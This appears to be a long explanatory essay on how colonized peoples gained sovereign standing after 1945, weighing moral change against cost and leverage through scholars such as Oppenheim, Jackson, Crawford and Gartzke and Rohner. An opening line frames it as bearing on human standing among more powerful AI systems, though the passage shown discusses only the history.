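# How colonized peoples gained sovereign standing after 1945, and what it suggests about human standing among AI systems

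## Who counted as a member of international society before and after decolonization

Decolonization was the break-up of the overseas empires and their replacement by independent states, most of it between 1945 and 1975. In 1945 colonial powers governed almost a third of the world's people. By 1975 only Hong Kong, Rhodesia, South West Africa (now Namibia) and some scattered small territories remained. Explanations fall roughly into four groups: people in the ruling countries came to think colonial rule was wrong; the colonies became too costly to hold; rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union forced the European empires out; or colonized peoples held the great powers to promises those powers had made for their own purposes. Some writers on artificial intelligence also study decolonization because it bears on whether humans living among more powerful AI systems could count on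 the systems' moral regard or would need leverage over them.

*Decolonization as Moment and Process* (Jansen and Osterhammel, 2017) defines decolonization as both an event and a change in values. The event is the dissolution of several intercontinental empires within about three decades, and the change in values is the lasting loss of legitimacy of any rule that most of a population experience as subjugation by outsiders. Either can happen without the other, since an empire can dissolve because it lost a war, and an institution can survive after people come to detest it. The definition does not settle whether the loss of legitimacy brought the empires down or followed from their fall.

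### International society, sovereignty and recognition

An international society is a group of political communities that recognize one another as bound by common rules and entitled to protection under them. The idea is central to the English School, a tradition in the study of international relations that developed largely around the London School of Economics from the 1950s. A member has standing, meaning that it holds rights of its own, while an outsider may count only as a member's property or ward.

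The members of modern international society are sovereign states, which answer to no higher authority and have equal legal rights. To gain this standing, a state needs a territory, a population and a working government, and the existing members have to accept it as one of themselves, which lawyers call recognition. A kingdom could govern itself for centuries and still lack standing in the society that European states had formed if those states declined to recognize it.

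### The order of 1900

*International Law* (Oppenheim, 1905) is useful evidence of how a lawyer of the time understood the rules of admission, because it was a beginners' textbook meant to describe the law as it was. A new state could join the "Family of Nations" on three conditions. It had to be civilized and in constant dealings with the existing members, it had to accept international law as binding on its future conduct, and the existing members had to agree to admit it. Oppenheim called a state civilized if its government and subjects could understand the principles of international law and act on them toward others, whether or not it was Christian. Some jurists held that the law extended to all of humanity and others that it applied only within Christendom, but Oppenheim thought neither view fitted the facts.

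The family of nations had grown from Christian Europe. It included the American republics that had begun as European colonies, and Oppenheim also counted the black republics of Haiti and Liberia. The great powers had admitted the Ottoman Empire by treaty in 1856, and Japan had joined recently. Oppenheim listed Persia, Siam, China, Korea and Abyssinia (Ethiopia) as doubtful because he thought they were certainly civilized, but not yet to the degree that the law required. The Congo Free State was a member, although King Leopold II of Belgium ruled it as a personal possession. Its membership gave the Congolese no standing, because recognition protected whoever held a territory against the other members but gave the people living there no rights against the holder.

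Oppenheim wrote that Christian morality ought obviously to govern the treatment of outsiders, but that the practice was frequently "arbitrary and barbarous" and the matter was one of "discretion, and not International Law". A standard textbook thus acknowledged the moral rule in 1905, yet the rule did not reliably restrain anyone. Anyone who attributes decolonization mainly to moral belief has to explain why such beliefs had more force after 1945 than they had then.

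Later scholars call the admission test the standard of civilization. Lyndel Prott (1987), in a review of Gerrit Gong's *The Standard of 'Civilization' in International Society*, lists the five requirements that Gong found in its most developed form. A civilized state

- guaranteed life, dignity and property, and freedom of travel, commerce and religion, especially to foreigners;
- had an organized bureaucracy and some capacity to defend itself;
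- kept to international law, including the laws of war, and maintained courts and published laws for foreigners and natives alike;
- kept up permanent diplomatic channels;
- broadly followed the customs of "civilized" society, which excluded slavery, polygamy and suttee (the burning of widows).

Gong objected that the test was circular. Its norms were those of liberal Europe, and a country that did not follow them was for that reason judged uncivilized. The test also included the capacity for self-defence, so a state that could not fight was, to that extent, judged unfit to have rights.

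Europeans refused to answer to the courts of a state they regarded as uncivilized, and they extracted treaties that kept their citizens under European law while abroad, an arrangement called extraterritoriality. After the Opium War of 1839–42, Britain threatened to bombard Nanking and imposed a settlement on China that fixed Chinese tariffs at a low rate and exempted British subjects from Chinese justice. A state could escape such terms only by convincing the Europeans that it had reformed.

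Japan's government remodelled its bureaucracy, army and political system on European lines, as HKW's *Das Mass der Zivilisation* recounts, and won a war against China in 1895. Oppenheim dated Japan's place among the great powers from that war. It is hard to tell whether the reforms or the victory earned Japan its standing, because the two coincided. Victory alone was apparently not enough, since Abyssinia routed an Italian army at Adwa in 1896 and was still on Oppenheim's list of doubtful cases nine years later.

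### Colonies, protectorates, dominions and settler colonies

The territories that European states ruled outright, or nearly so, ranked below the doubtful cases in an order with several levels. *An English School Analysis of Colonialism* (Basu Mellish, 2026) describes the arrangement as a hierarchical view of sovereignty, under which the colonial world had neither recognition nor the protection that came with it.

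In a colony in the narrow sense, the ruling state (the metropole) held sovereignty and governed through its own officials. In a protectorate, a local ruler usually kept his throne and some domestic authority, while the protecting power controlled foreign relations and often much more. In practice the two often differed little, and Jansen and Osterhammel stress that no empire organized its possessions consistently.

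The dominions ranked much higher. From 1907, this was the name for the parts of the British Empire that ran their own affairs through elected institutions, under loose supervision by the Crown. By 1910 there were four: Canada, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa. They became fully sovereign in 1931.

A "settler colony" was a colony where a substantial number of Europeans had come to live, usually taking land and political power. The term describes the colony's population, not its legal status. All four dominions began as settler colonies, as did Algeria, Kenya and Southern Rhodesia, where the settlers remained a minority. Self-government for a settler colony could leave the rest of its inhabitants worse off. South Africa excluded its black majority from politics, and racial segregation there reached its height after British rule had ended. The white settlers of Southern Rhodesia unilaterally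 declared independence in 1965 to keep power out of African hands. A territory could therefore become sovereign before most of its people gained standing.

The American revolutions are also a limited precedent for decolonization after 1945. Between the 1770s and the 1820s, most of the American mainland left the British and Spanish empires. Except in Haiti, which became independent in 1804, these revolutions freed Europeans and their descendants from European rule. They established that colonists could leave an empire, but in 1945 it was still largely an open question whether conquered peoples whom Europeans regarded as incapable of self-government could do so.

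### From 51 members to 144

The United Nations estimates that 750 million people, almost a third of humanity, lived in dependent territories when it began its work in 1945. Jansen and Osterhammel count 644 million in 1938, excluding the dominions. The counts differ in date and perhaps in what they include, but the order of magnitude is clear.

Very few of these people had a voice in the new organization. Four of its 51 founding members were African: Egypt, Ethiopia, Liberia and South Africa. Membership did not always mean sovereignty, either. India was a founding member of the United Nations while still under British rule, and so were the Ukrainian and Byelorussian republics of the Soviet Union. India had also belonged to the League of Nations, and Jansen and Osterhammel suggest this was partly because its membership gave Britain a second vote in disguise.

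Decolonization began in South and Southeast Asia. Britain partitioned India when it left in 1947, and about 15 million people fled or were expelled across the new borders with Pakistan. Ho Chi Minh proclaimed Vietnam's independence in September 1945, quoting the American Declaration of Independence, and fought the French from 1946 to 1954. In Indonesia, the violence that followed Japan's surrender lasted until 1949, when the Netherlands gave up its largest colony.

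After 1945 some colonial experts accepted that European rule was ending in Asia, but almost all expected it to last in Africa. Within about a decade it was ending there too. Morocco, Tunisia and Sudan joined the United Nations in 1956, Ghana in 1957 and Guinea in 1958. In 1960 the organization admitted seventeen states, sixteen of them African (Jansen and Osterhammel put the year's total at eighteen, but the official list has seventeen). Algeria followed in 1962 after eight years of war.

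Portugal, whose empire was the oldest, kept its colonies longest. Its African colonies became independent in 1974 and 1975, and Guinea-Bissau, Cape Verde, Mozambique, São Tomé and Príncipe, and finally Angola joined the United Nations between 1974 and 1976. The UN had 144 members at the beginning of 1976, according to the German journal *Vereinte Nationen* (1976). Forty-seven were African, compared with four of the founding members.

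The rise from 51 to 144 somewhat overstates the effect of decolonization, since long-sovereign states such as Sweden, Italy, Spain and Japan also joined in these years. Decolonization can also be seen in the number of colonies, which fell from 163 in 1913 to 68 in 1965.

Thomas and Thompson (2018) argue in *Rethinking Decolonization* that the outcome these figures show was not inevitable. Many people under colonial rule made demands that did not require a state of their own, and in French-speaking Africa some sought political inclusion, social benefits and cultural respect within the empire. If France had granted them full equality, they might have gained standing as citizens without their territories becoming sovereign. An account of how colonized peoples gained standing therefore also has to explain why it took the form of sovereignty almost everywhere.

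### What moral change and leverage predict

The rival explanations rely on two ideas, moral change and leverage. Moral change is a change in what people believe to be right that would alter their conduct even if what they stood to gain or lose stayed the same. Leverage is the ability to impose losses, or withhold benefits, that the stronger party cares about. Everyone agrees that both were present after 1945, but they disagree about which one led to colonized peoples gaining sovereign standing. To make progress on that question, we have to ask where the two would lead us to expect different outcomes.

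The order in which colonies became independent can help show whether leverage or moral change was decisive. If leverage was decisive, the first to leave should be the colonies that were hardest to hold relative to what they yielded, such as those with large populations, well-organized parties, unions or guerrillas, or a powerful ally abroad. A colony worth very little might also leave early, since a small push would be enough. If moral change was decisive, departures should follow changes in opinion in the metropole. If the British had come to think it wrong to rule other peoples, they would have had the same reason to leave the Gambia as to leave India, so the delay between strong and weak colonies should be short.

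One version of the moral view makes this prediction harder to test. Many administrators, especially British ones, held that a people earned self-government by becoming ready for it, and Jansen and Osterhammel describe a school of explanation built on this idea. On this view, the colonies with the most schooling, courts and experience of elected councils would become independent first. But these colonies also tended to have the best-organized nationalists. Both accounts would predict India's early independence, so it does little to help us choose between them.

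Weak colonies are a better test of whether leverage or moral change ended colonial rule. If leverage was the cause, a small island with no army, important export or ally should remain a colony indefinitely, unless it costs more than it brings in. If moral change was the cause, the island should become independent like the others. At first sight, the outcome favours moral change. The United Nations now lists only seventeen non-self-governing territories, with fewer than two million inhabitants between them, and Nauru, with about 10,000 people, is a member state. Many of the newly independent states could not defend their own borders.

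Yet a weak colony could benefit from pressure it did not exert itself, if revolts in large colonies had made empire expensive and disreputable in general or if other governments were willing to take up its case. Alternatively, the metropole may have had no further use for it. The territories that remain dependent are not straightforward evidence either, because some of their inhabitants, such as those of Gibraltar, show no strong wish to end that status.

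The predictions of leverage and moral change differ most where a colony was easy to keep. Leverage gives the colonial power no reason to leave such a colony, while moral change does, because by definition it would alter conduct even if the burdens of ruling stayed the same. Such cases are hard to find, because those burdens include soldiers, subsidies, lost trade, quarrels with allies and hostile votes at the United Nations. After December 1960, when the General Assembly condemned colonialism in Resolution 1514, even a peaceful and solvent colony could cause diplomatic trouble.

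### Why the two are hard to separate

A moral objection at home also puts political pressure on a government that ignores it. A cabinet with no qualms about a colony might still withdraw if newspapers reported torture there, voters were disgusted, conscripts' parents protested, and the governing party expected to lose the next election. The ministers' own moral beliefs would not have changed, and as they saw it, they would have yielded to leverage. But that pressure would not have existed without moral change among the voters. Moral change seems to explain why the voters acted and leverage why the ministers did, so a full account of the withdrawal would include both.

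Historians' categories often combine self-interested and moral reasons for ending colonial rule. In one of the explanatory models that Jansen and Osterhammel distinguish, which they call unburdening, the metropole gives up colonies that are no longer worth keeping. The burdens they list include fiscal cost, political risk, damage to the colonizer's reputation, and dwindling public support at home. The last two were often burdens because people thought colonial rule was wrong.

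Opponents of empire understood this and used it. Thomas and Thompson describe how movements that could not win militarily publicized the mistreatment of colonial subjects and appealed to opinion abroad, so that "the moral disarmament of imperialism" became their preferred strategy. This was a form of leverage, since it aimed to make colonial rule harder to maintain. But it could not work if everyone acted purely on calculation, because exposure hurts a government only if some audience objects to what it sees or a rival can exploit the objections of others.

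The cost of keeping a colony can also shape beliefs about it. A public that has paid for a long colonial war may sincerely conclude that the colony was never rightfully its own. Timing can help distinguish the cases, because people who objected while the colony was still peaceful and profitable cannot have been reacting to the cost of a war. Papers in which ministers and officials explained themselves to one another can also help, since they had no audience to impress. Those papers have gaps, and some of the worst concern the violence that colonial powers used to stay. Many of the files are lost, some because officials deliberately destroyed them, and others remain closed.

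## The view that changed moral belief ended empire

Many of the states that came out of decolonization became sovereign even though they could barely govern. The political scientist Robert Jackson (1987) based his case for the moral explanation on this in *Quasi-states, dual regimes, and neoclassical theory*. He called these states "quasi-states" and wrote that they were independent "largely by international courtesy". The moral explanation can therefore be argued without evidence of what ministers told one another in private, which is harder to observe.

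### A right that no longer depended on capacity

Jackson distinguished positive sovereignty, a state's capacity for effective and civil government, from negative sovereignty, a right against outsiders that he identified with self-determination. Under the rules that Oppenheim described in 1905, a government had to show capacity before the existing members of international society would admit it. Former colonies received negative sovereignty first, and when Jackson wrote, many had yet to show much of that capacity. He concluded that the rules of sovereignty arguably favoured the weak for the first time in modern history.

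If a people has a right to self-determination however weak its institutions, a colonial power wrongs that people by continuing to rule it, though in 1900 it would have been within its rights. Jackson cited the jurist Ian Brownlie, who placed self-determination among the peremptory rules of international law, which states cannot set aside even by treaty. Brownlie added that the principle now counted against anyone who defended colonial rule by pointing to its effective government.

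Jackson thought the decisive change was in international norms and expectations, according to *States and Quasi-states*, a summary of the opening chapter of his later book by the research service GSDRC. A skeptic might argue instead that the colonies had become more capable, but weak and strong governments have always existed side by side.

The new states also survived. In *Why Africa's Weak States Persist*, Jackson and Rosberg observed that the states of Black Africa had some of the least developed institutions in the world and frequent political upheaval, yet nobody had changed their borders by force. They credited the international society of states with keeping these countries in existence. If power alone decided who was sovereign, we would expect stronger neighbours to have absorbed some of them.

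This is good evidence that a rule changed, but weaker evidence that moral belief changed it, because people may obey a norm (a shared expectation of proper conduct) out of conviction or out of fear of the consequences. In 1964, for example, African governments pledged to respect the frontiers they had at independence. Each could have lost territory if frontiers were reopened, so even a government with no moral views would have had reason to make the pledge.

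### Turning the case against slavery on empire

To show that a moral belief helped end empire, we need to explain how people came to hold it. Neta Crawford's *Argument and Change in World Politics* (2002) offers an explanation that covers five centuries. She starts by observing that coercing people for long periods is very expensive, so even governments that use force have to persuade someone. In her analysis, a practical argument has a premise about what is good, a premise about what brings it about, and a conclusion about what to do. Opponents can dispute either premise, deny that the conclusion follows, or say the action isn't feasible. They can also argue by analogy, claiming that a disputed case resembles one that everybody has already settled.

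The usual defence of empire held that backward peoples ought to advance, that European rule advanced them, and that Europeans therefore ought to rule. Evidence of forced labour weakened the second premise. The abolition of slavery also provided a settled case to argue from, because someone who accepts that no person may own another will find it harder to explain why one people may own another.

Forced labour was a good target because the colonies relied on it. In the chapter *Decolonizing bodies*, Crawford argues that the colonizers were too few or too unwilling to do the necessary work, and that the colonized often wanted nothing to do with them. Forced labourers built the roads and railways that transported what other forced labourers had produced. None of these colonies, she writes, would have endured without unfree labour. Reformers who attacked it were therefore attacking something essential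 to colonial rule, even when they did not oppose empire itself.

The belief that slavery was wrong had earlier been used to justify conquest. In the 1880s, half a century after Britain had abolished slavery in most of its own empire, European governments gave the suppression of the African slave trade as a reason for occupying African territory. Europeans could already have compared ruling a people to owning a person, but few did. Crawford's account shows how the argument against slavery could be turned against empire, but it doesn't explain why that happened when it did.

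Her point about labour also makes it harder to separate belief from cost as explanations for the end of empire. If colonies depended on unfree labour, restricting it made them less profitable. A cabinet that gave up a colony in 1960 because it was unprofitable may have been responding to the effects of an earlier, successful moral campaign. Crawford acknowledges in *Alternative explanations, counterfactuals, and causation* that there are "powerful alternative explanations" based on economics and the balance of power.

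### Conversion and pressure

Daniel Philpott (2001), in *Revolutions in Sovereignty*, explains more specifically how moral beliefs come to influence governments. He compares colonial independence with the Peace of Westphalia of 1648, which he takes as the origin of Europe's system of sovereign states. He argues that both followed a revolution in ideas about justice. The Protestant Reformation prepared the way for Westphalia, and nationalism and the idea of racial equality prepared the way for the end of empire.

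He argues that ideas work in two ways. They shape identities, so someone who comes to see himself as a member of a nation rather than the subject of a distant king wants different things from politics. They are also a form of social power, because people who adopt them organize, then lobby, protest and rebel until politicians who have not changed their minds find the old order too troublesome to defend.

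Philpott tests this by looking at when and where independence came. If he is right, it should come soon after the new ideas arrive and go furthest where people voice them most loudly, while changes in class structure, technology or the balance of power should fit the dates less well. He applies the test to Britain and France, and disputes that their empires collapsed solely because keeping them had come to take more money and lives. Most people who emphasize those burdens could accept this modest claim, since it denies only that they were the sole cause.

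Social power gives people leverage over ministers, even when they exert it out of conviction. Nobody doubts that African and Asian nationalists believed in their cause, but whether the rulers' beliefs changed too is disputed. *Decolonization as Moment and Process* called empire's lasting loss of legitimacy part of decolonization itself. *Decolonisation and The Erosion of the Imperial Idea* (2021) goes further and says that people rejected the idea of empire after 1945, whereas earlier revolts had brought down only particular empires. But it gives much of the credit to the colonized and warns against treating the change as the spread of European ideas. That version of the moral view may be the most accurate, and it could hold even if rulers gave way only because they had to.

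### The Gambia and Nauru

The Gambia and Nauru were both too weak to force their rulers out. The Gambia is a strip of land along a river, surrounded by Senegal except at the coast. Its economy depended on groundnut exports, and it became independent in February 1965 without a war.

The strongest support for Jackson's view that the rule itself had changed is probably the difference between what Britain could do with the Gambia in the 1870s and in 1965. In the 1870s, British ministers who doubted the colony's value discussed handing it to France in exchange for French posts elsewhere on the coast. By 1965, no British government could have traded the Gambians to another empire. Erik Gartzke and Dominic Rohner argue that economic development reduced the rewards of holding territory, and it is plausible that the Gambia was not worth keeping. But the Gambia had been poor for a long time. Cost may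 explain why Britain wanted to leave on both occasions, but it does not explain why the colony could go to a rival power in the 1870s and only to its own people in 1965.

The Gambia's later history fits it too. Senegal had the stronger army, but when its troops entered the Gambia in 1981, they came at the president's request to put down a coup. The two countries then formed a confederation, which broke up in 1989 and left the Gambia a separate state. Jackson had noted that nearly all foreign intervention in independent Black Africa was by invitation.

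A better version of the cost argument is that a colony could become expensive even without a war, if its people could claim what citizens of the colonizing country received. Frederick Cooper's *Decolonizing Decolonization* (2025) describes how people in French Africa used the partial citizenship they gained in 1946 to demand equal wages, veterans' benefits and access to schools and medical care. From the mid-1950s France gave real power to the individual territories, partly to deflect those demands. But France had extended citizenship to try to make its empire legitimate again, so the expense came partly from a moral argument the government felt it had to answer.

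Nauru's independence is harder to explain by cost because the island was valuable. Australia administered it on behalf of itself, New Zealand and Britain, and all three obtained phosphate there for fertilizer. The Nauruans numbered only a few thousand and had no army, yet Nauru became independent in January 1968. A cost theorist can argue that the deposits were running down and that Australia could keep buying phosphate from an independent Nauru. But buying on a seller's terms is usually worse than controlling the supply, so there must have been some pressure to leave. Much of it came through the United Nations, which supervised Nauru as a trust territory. We therefore cannot infer from Nauru's independence how far Australian ministers had come to think their rule was wrong.

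### Why the ideas took effect only after 1945

The most obvious objection to the moral view is that the ideas were old. *The norm of decolonization* (Goertz 1994) defines the norm as a right of colonies and dependent territories to self-determination and eventually to independence, and traces it to the American and French Revolutions, around 1800. If the idea had been enough to end empire, the empires should not have grown for another century. Even Woodrow Wilson, who championed self-determination, became less enthusiastic when the Irish asked him to act on it (Klabbers 2019, *Shrinking Self-determination*).

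Constructivists, who hold that ideas help define what states see as their interests, have several replies. Goertz's own history suggests that the idea of 1800 was narrower than the one that prevailed in 1960. It applied at first to colonies that Europeans had settled, and the British developed it during the nineteenth century for places such as Australia and New Zealand. It was later extended to everyone else. This is a good reply because it replaces a vague idea of freedom with a particular belief, that race does not affect a people's claim to rule itself, and we can investigate when that belief spread. Christian Reus-Smit looks instead to the human rights that governments negotiated after the war.

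Crawford replies that the change had long been under way. In her chapter *Self-determination*, she argues that reformers between 1750 and the 1930s altered colonial practice so much that the institution that ended in the mid-twentieth century was "not quite the same" as it had been at its height. The independence of seventy territories between 1945 and 1979 then put into effect beliefs people had already worked out. She explains much of what happened in these years by path dependence, in which earlier decisions narrowed later ones, and by the institutions that embodied those decisions.

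That may well be true, but it does not explain the date. A process that began in 1750 could equally have ended the empires in 1920 or 1990. Something had to set off the rapid collapse after 1945, and the war produced several possible causes unrelated to belief, including indebted colonial powers and two superpowers outside the old imperial system. Philpott's test of time and place is stricter, but Britain and France both had elections and a fairly free press, so converts there could put pressure on ministers. Portugal was a dictatorship that faced the same arguments and fought on in Africa until its own officers overthrew the government in 1974. On this evidence, moral argument could end an empire only if the public could punish ministers or a war had exhausted the government.

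### Whether governments still feel bound

Goertz judged that by 1980 the norm was virtually uncontested and that people discussed colonialism mainly as history. If governments gave up empire from conviction, they should keep rejecting it even when taking territory looks attractive, but if they gave it up because it was no longer profitable, some should return to it when it becomes profitable again.

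In the 1980s even governments that used force abroad usually looked for an excuse. Jackson pointed out that the United States justified its invasion of Grenada partly by a request from neighbouring Caribbean states, and that the Soviet Union claimed an invitation to Afghanistan from a regime it had installed. Governments don't need an excuse for conduct that everyone permits, so offering one suggests that a rule still has some force.

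Cooper argues that this restraint is weakening. In July 2025, he noted that the president of the United States had proposed sovereignty over Gaza, the Panama Canal, Greenland and Canada. He called this "reimperialization", the rebuilding of empire in new circumstances, and objected that, like colonialism, it treated the inhabitants' wishes as irrelevant. He considered Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 the most blatant case, because its stated aim was to eliminate Ukraine as a state and Ukrainians as a distinct people. He concluded that American proposals and Russian actions were calling into question norms that had seemed settled.

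Governments nevertheless still use the language of self-determination, including some that threaten it. In his address to Congress in March 2025, Donald Trump told Greenlanders that he supported their right to determine their own future, then said that the United States would get the island one way or the other. Russia held what it called referendums before annexing Ukrainian territory. France's use of the language is less cynical. At least fourteen people died in New Caledonia in 2024 after the French government proposed to give more settlers the vote. A year later, Cooper reports, the French minister for overseas territories still spoke of the need to complete decolonization and protect the right of self-determination.

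Condemnation can also have effects when it does not reverse a conquest. In October 2022 the General Assembly declared Russia's annexations invalid by 143 votes to 5. Russia kept the land it held but could not obtain general recognition of its title. Conquerors in 1900 could usually expect such recognition from one another. Greenland would be a harder test than Ukraine of whether moral belief restrains conquest, because its inhabitants could do almost nothing to resist an American occupation. Even there, belief would not be the only restraint, since seizing the island from Denmark, an American ally, would put the alliance at risk.

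## The view that colonies became too costly to hold

A powerful state may also leave weaker peoples alone because taking them would cost more than it brought in. In *The political economy of imperialism, decolonization, and development*, Gartzke and Rohner observe that most states strong enough to take and hold territory no longer seem eager to do so. They argue that this is because the logic of empire has changed, rather than because powerful countries have become "kinder and gentler". Their theory, which reached its final form in 2011, uses the same few causes to explain why empires grew and why they ended, which makes it more demanding than a list of the troubles Britain and France had after 1945.

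### How conquest stops paying

A new weapon or means of transport lets a small force defeat a large one, and the state that has it can expand easily until its opponents acquire it too. The Abyssinian soldiers who routed the Italians at Adwa, for example, carried modern rifles that their emperor had bought abroad. Gartzke and Rohner use this pattern to explain why empires have come and gone in cycles.

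One explanation for why states stopped wanting new colonies after the last cycle of colonization is economic development. In a farming economy, most wealth is in the land, so a state can gain wealth by seizing land. In an industrial economy, much more of it comes from skills, machinery and organization, which are hard to seize and easy to ruin. Land and minerals remain useful to a rich country, but they matter less than what its people can produce at home.

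Development also raises wages, which makes soldiers more expensive because they could be working in factories instead. Rich countries' armies respond by replacing soldiers with machines. That works fairly well in battle, but a bomber cannot staff a roadblock, collect taxes or find out which households are feeding guerrillas. Occupation still needs large numbers of people, so it becomes more expensive as wages rise.

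Finally, a country does not need to own a mine if it can buy the ore. Gartzke and Rohner argue that once conquest is no longer profitable for the great powers, they also stop feeling pressure to own every stage of production. This helps explain why the empires ended at about the same time, since a government worries less about controlling its own sources of rubber or oil when its rivals keep theirs open to trade.

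The argument about trade has some well-known weaknesses. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, report the criticism that trade's net effect on war is uncertain, because a state with more to lose from war becomes more cautious, which may make its enemy bolder. Another criticism is that governments' trade policies may matter more than the volume of trade.

Algeria illustrates both sides of the argument. French companies found oil in the Sahara in 1956, when France was already fighting to keep Algeria. The 1962 peace agreement protected their concessions, so France could give up the territory and keep the oil. But in 1971 Algeria took majority control of the French companies. Marta Musso examines the oil industry's role in Algerian decolonization in a chapter of Smith and Jeppesen's *Britain, France and the Decolonization of Africa*.

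### The model and a worked example

The appendix to Gartzke and Rohner's article sets out the decision as a comparison of two payoffs. In simplified symbols, a state that holds a colony receives

A · L^a · K^b + [1/2 + θ(eF − sD)] · R − W

and a state that stays at home receives

A · K^b

The symbols have these meanings:

- A is the productivity of the home economy, and K is its capital.
- L is the share of the home population's time that goes into production, and F is the share that goes into holding the colony, so L + F = 1.
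- R is the value of what there is to take in the colony.
- D is the effort that the colonized put into resistance, s is how effective that effort is, and e is how effective the occupiers are.
- θ measures how far fighting changes the division of R. If the two sides' efforts cancel out, each gets half.
- W is a fixed cost of having an empire at all.
- The exponents a and b are below 1, so each additional worker or unit of capital adds less than the one before.

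Leaving W aside, it is worth sending the first soldiers abroad only if

θ · e · R > a · A · K^b

The left side is what additional effort gains in the colony, and the right side is what the same effort would have produced at home. A military invention raises e. Development raises A and K, which raises the right side, but R does not rise as fast. When modern weapons reach the colony, s rises. This does not directly affect the condition, but it reduces the state's share of R until the colony may no longer cover the fixed cost.

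The following invented figures show how a rise in wages alone can make a colony too costly to hold. A colony brings the metropole £10 million a year after paying for its own civil administration. Holding it takes 20,000 soldiers from home, and its share of a naval base costs £1 million.

| Illustrative example, £ million a year | Soldier costs £300 | Soldier costs £600 |
|---|---|---|
| Income from the colony | 10 | 10 |
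| Garrison of 20,000 | −6 | −12 |
| Share of the naval base | −1 | −1 |
| Profit or loss | +3 | −3 |

The colony breaks even when a soldier costs £450. Above that, it loses money even if nobody rebels and its exports do not fall. The same rise in wages would affect a fleet with £5 million of ships and fuel and 2,000 sailors much less, raising its cost from £5.6 million to £6.2 million.

Fixed costs help explain why empires ended quickly even though wages had been rising slowly for decades. If the base in the example serves three colonies and one becomes independent, the other two must each cover £1.5 million instead of £1 million. A colony that had made a small profit could then make a loss, and if it left too, the last colony would have to cover the full £3 million. Gartzke and Rohner suggest that in real empires, too, the remaining colonies became more expensive to administer as others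 left.

In Gartzke and Rohner's model, rising productivity at home can make the end of an empire either more likely or less likely. The state withdraws some of its soldiers, but the colonized then resist less, which makes what remains of the empire cheaper to hold. Growth is more likely to end the empire when, among other things, the home economy is still fairly unproductive and the colony's resources are valuable.

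### Resistance inside the colony

In this model, nationalism can raise costs by supplying committed fighters, who make resistance more effective, or by prompting strikes and non-cooperation, which hinder the occupiers. Gartzke and Rohner cite Gandhi's civil disobedience campaign as an example of non-cooperation. They also consider whether nationalism was partly a by-product of the colonies becoming unsustainable, because once this was clear, ambitious local leaders had good reason to organize movements that would put them in power afterwards.

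They judge that nationalism hastened the end of empire but did not cause it by itself. Nationalism had spread around the world by the 1930s, they point out, yet the empires lasted another generation, and states that care enough about a territory have kept occupying it despite determined nationalist resistance. In their view, the critical change was that potential conquerors no longer wanted territory, at least for what they could extract from it. But whether a state wants a colony depends partly on what it costs to hold, and much of that cost came from people who refused to cooperate.

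Grossman and Iyigun (1997), in *Population Increase and the End of Colonialism*, trace the end of colonial rule mainly to population growth within the colonies. In their model, colonized people divide their time between productive work and what they call subversive activity. As the population grows, an individual has more to gain from subversion, until the colony becomes a net burden on the ruling government.

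Suppose a day's labour on a plantation pays ten pence, and a day of sabotage, smuggling or organizing is worth eight pence to the person who does it. Most people will work on the plantation. If the population then doubles on the same land, the extra workers may push the wage down to six pence. Subversion would then be worth more than plantation work, even if nobody's opinion of foreign rule had changed.

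Their model also predicts, less obviously, that colonies where one employer dominated the labour market had less subversion. An employer that hires nearly everyone bears nearly all the losses from unrest, so it has a reason to prevent unrest, while one planter among hundreds leaves the problem to the others. We might therefore expect a company mining town to be quieter than a district of competing farms, although the company's greater power to punish could also explain the difference.

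A related model, *Decolonization* (2008), explains why the colonizer could not keep the peace just by sharing the profits. It assumes that independence gives a colony some benefit that no agreement with the colonizer can provide. The cost of a revolution varies unpredictably, and when it is low, the colonizer has to concede independence. Independence in this model depends on whether the colony could revolt successfully, so it can come without a revolt.

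If rising wages in the colonizing countries were decisive, the richest powers should have left first. The most crowded colonies should have gained independence first if the decisive factor was population growth there. Portugal was one of the poorest countries in western Europe, so its late departure fits the wage explanation, but its dictatorship could explain the delay equally well. Population growth fits India better than Nauru, whose few thousand people could not have made phosphate mining unprofitable by resisting.

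### Whether the empire had ever paid

If colonies had never been profitable, a loss of profit could not explain why the colonial powers gave them up. The Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA), a free-market think tank in London, comes close to saying that Britain's colonies never made a profit. Its *Imperial Measurement* argues that Britain owed little of its wealth to its colonies or to slave trading, and may even have lost money on them overall. It says colonial profits could have financed perhaps 7 to 15 per cent of British investment, and that much of the trade would have happened without an empire. In the IEA's *Costs of Colonialism Outweighed the Benefits* (2024), Kristian Niemietz cites an estimate that British taxes could have been a quarter lower without the cost of maintaining an empire.

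A national total may not show who paid for an empire and who gained from it. Lance Davis and Robert Huttenback's *Mammon and the Pursuit of Empire* (1986), which covers 1860 to 1912, concluded that British taxpayers bore the cost of defending the empire while investors took much of the gain. Davis and Huttenback were testing J. A. Hobson and Lenin's theory that investors' search for better returns had driven imperial expansion. In a review of the book, Balachandran (1990) expected its methods and conclusions to remain controversial.

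An empire that loses money for the nation can therefore survive as long as the people who profit from it have more influence than the people who pay for it. Gartzke and Rohner include democratization among the forces that may have sped up the collapse, and the spread of the vote could have given more influence to the people who paid. But nearly all British adults could vote from 1928, and they did not use their votes to end the empire.

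The colonized also paid much of the cost. Gresham College's *Who Benefited from the British Empire?* describes the nineteenth-century argument that Britain was draining £30 million a year from India. Indian taxes paid for salaries, pensions and government expenses in Britain, officials sent their savings home, and India had to service its loans. This matters for the cost theory because an empire is much cheaper to hold when its subjects pay for their own occupation.

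Britain also held India largely with Indian soldiers, and rising wages in Britain did not make those soldiers more expensive. This is a difficulty for any explanation that relies on wages at home. The explanation works better after the Second World War. Britain had agreed to pay for much of the Indian army's service overseas, and India ended the war as Britain's creditor. When Indian sailors mutinied in February 1946, British ministers had reason to doubt that they could go on ruling India without sending many more British troops.

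### Why weakened empires first tightened their hold

Britain lost much of its foreign wealth in the war. *Policy for the Sterling Area* puts its overseas assets at about £4,500 million in 1938 and £4,200 million in 1950, when a pound bought only about 40 per cent of what it had in 1938. The real value of the assets had fallen by about two-thirds, largely because Britain had sold so many of them to pay for the war. Net income from overseas investments covered nearly 20 per cent of British imports in 1938 but less than 5 per cent in 1950.

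When they were poorest, the Netherlands fought to recover Indonesia, France fought to recover Vietnam, and Britain enlarged its colonial administration. If poverty made governments give up colonies, they should have left then. Britain's Colonial Service recruited specialists in agriculture, health, engineering, education and fisheries. *British Aid*, a survey from the Overseas Development Institute, reports that in 1945 Parliament passed a new Colonial Development and Welfare Act and the government asked the colonies for development plans. The official papers in *The Labour Government* also refer to a Colonial Development Corporation and a Colonial Economic Policy Committee.

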